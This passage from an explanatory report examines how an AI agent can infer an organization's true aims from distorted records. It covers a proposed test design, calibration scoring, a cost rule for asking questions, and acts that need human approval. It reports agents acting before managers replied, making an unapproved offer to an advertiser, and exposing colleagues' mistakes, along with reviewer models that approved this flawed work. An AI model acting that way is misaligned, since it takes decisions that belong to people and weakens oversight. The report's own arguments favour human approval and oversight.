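| Candid notes rewritten in a stiff, formal tone | Whether the agent reacts to tone instead of content |
| Frightened notes plus the memo announcing the audit | Whether the agent uses information about exposure when it has it |
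| The full list of events | Whether the agent can infer the aim when nobody hides anything |

The strict companies are another control. Their clerks have few exceptions to hide, even under threat, so an agent that suspects everyone will often misjudge these companies.

At least some of the writers should be people, because a language model told to write defensively may use euphemisms that another model easily recognizes. Even so, the test would probably understate how much defensive writing distorts real records, because its writers would risk a few dollars while clerks risk their jobs.

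The tester should compare how often the agent infers the right aim across each pair, how many new requests it handles as the company would want, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it correctly identifies the aims of 90 of 100 companies from notes by candid employees, but only 60 from notes by frightened ones. The drop isn't necessarily the agent's fault, because the frightened employees may have left out the answer. If its average confidence also falls from 90% to 60%, the agent has accounted for the missing information, but if its confidence stays at 90%, it is overconfident.

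A standard measure of this is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. With 60 right answers out of 100, an agent that always states 90% scores 0.33, while one that always states 60% scores 0.24.

Some real organizations have produced pairs of this kind. The Federal Reserve has short minutes and full transcripts of the same meetings, so a tester could have an agent estimate from the minutes how many members objected, then check the estimate against the transcripts. But those transcripts are probably in current models' training data. Hospitals' incident files, paired with an independent review of the same patients' medical records, would be a better test if neither were public.

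### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that wrongly charging a struggling customer costs the water company 100, and a question to a colleague costs 10. If *p* is the chance that charging the fee is wrong, acting without asking has an expected cost of 100*p*. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

100*p* > 10, or *p* > 10%.

The table applies this to the ten "policy followed" notes, using the odds that the writer model gave for them.

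| What the agent assumes about the clerks | Odds that the company is strict | Chance of error | Expected cost of not asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are candid | 5,700 to 1 | 0.02% | 0.02 | No |
| There is a 10% chance that all are afraid | 17 to 1 | 6% | 6 | No |
| There is a 50% chance that all are afraid | 3.4 to 1 | 23% | 23 | Yes |
| They disguise five exceptions in six | 1.7 to 1 | 37% | 37 | Yes |

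An agent that assumes the clerks are candid sees no reason to ask, so it never gets the answer that could show it was wrong. With these costs, an agent should ask once it thinks there is about a 19% chance that the clerks are afraid.

One answer can also settle many cases. Even at 5,700 to 1, the expected loss adds up to 10 after about 570 requests, so an agent that will handle 1,000 should ask once about the general aim, preferably early, before it has treated hundreds of customers the same way.

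The agent shouldn't estimate how much harm a mistake would do from the archive alone, because protective records can distort that estimate too. If nobody at the school records when people fall, leaving the steps icy looks almost harmless. The developer should use outside evidence to set a minimum for how heavily the agent weighs serious harm.

Asking questions has drawbacks beyond the time it takes people to answer. One user interviewed by Qadri and colleagues said that people would take time to explain something to a junior colleague, but expected an agent to bring value. The agent also has to decide how long to wait for a reply. Barres and colleagues counted 573 failed checks where an agent waited past a deadline, and 154 where it asked the right person but acted before they could reply. The water company's agent could put the fee on hold, say when it needs an answer, and ask somebody else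 if none arrives.

### Whom to ask

A question helps only as much as the answer reduces the chance of error. If that chance is *p* before the answer and *r* after it, asking saves 100(*p* − *r*) and is worthwhile only if this exceeds 10. Suppose *p* is 37%. A manager who would say "follow the policy" whatever she wanted leaves the chance of error at 37%, so asking her wastes 10. Asking a clerk who can speak freely and whose answer lowers it to 5% saves 32.

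A manager's answer can easily be self-protective, since the agent will probably store it and an auditor may read it later. The only safe answer to "Do you want clerks to follow the late-fee policy?" is yes. The agent will learn more by describing a real choice: "This customer has paid on time for six years and missed one bill while in hospital. Should I charge the $25?" It could also ask two people with opposite concerns, such as a manager responsible for lost revenue and one responsible for complaints. If both would waive the fee, that is fairly strong evidence that the organization wants it waived. If they disagree, the agent should ask whoever has the authority to decide.

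The agent should take questions of fact to whoever saw what happened, and questions of permission to whoever owns the decision. A clerk knows how often colleagues disguise waivers but can't authorize the agent to do it. The customer may be the best person to ask why a payment was late, but also has something to gain from the answer.

The agent should avoid exposing the people whose records prompted its question. If it asks a manager, "Why did Maria code 40 waivers as billing errors?", Maria may be punished and her colleagues will hide their waivers more carefully. Barres and colleagues counted 244 failed checks in which agents raised a colleague's apparent mistake in public. The agent could describe the type of case without naming anyone, although people in a small office may still guess whom it means.

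If a manager with authority over fees tells the agent to charge one, the agent should normally do so even if it suspects she would privately prefer to waive it. Her answer may be weak evidence of what she wants, but it is still an instruction. An agent that overrode instructions whenever it thought the manager wanted something else would be more dangerous than one that charged some unnecessary fees.

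### Acts that need approval anyway

The rule for asking depends on the agent's estimate of its own error, which a misleading archive can push close to zero. Some acts should therefore need a person's approval however confident the agent is:

- Making an offer, promise or large payment to somebody outside the organization, unless the agent already has authority for it
- Denying somebody money or treatment that the organization may owe them
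- Sharing confidential information with somebody new
- Deleting or rewriting records, including the agent's own logs
- Accusing an employee of misconduct
- Relaxing a safety limit, or turning an exception into a general rule

These acts are hard to undo, or they harm people who had no say in them. Approval should come from someone with authority over the matter, and it can't make an unlawful act acceptable.

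Telling an agent to reason longer is not enough. In the tests by Barres and colleagues, agents that reasoned more failed to take required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. A second model's opinion isn't a reliable safeguard either. Five models each reviewed the two failed attempts at the television task three times, without seeing the checks, and approved the agent's work in all 30 reviews. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 noticed that the agent had made the offer before the sales manager answered, but reasoned that scheduling the slot was up to the agent.

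The software should therefore enforce the limit. At the television station, the email tool could block any offer of airtime to an advertiser until the sales manager approves it. The request for approval should include the evidence against the agent's conclusion, such as an unusual number of "billing error" codes. The list of acts that require approval also has to stay short, because a manager who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them out of habit.
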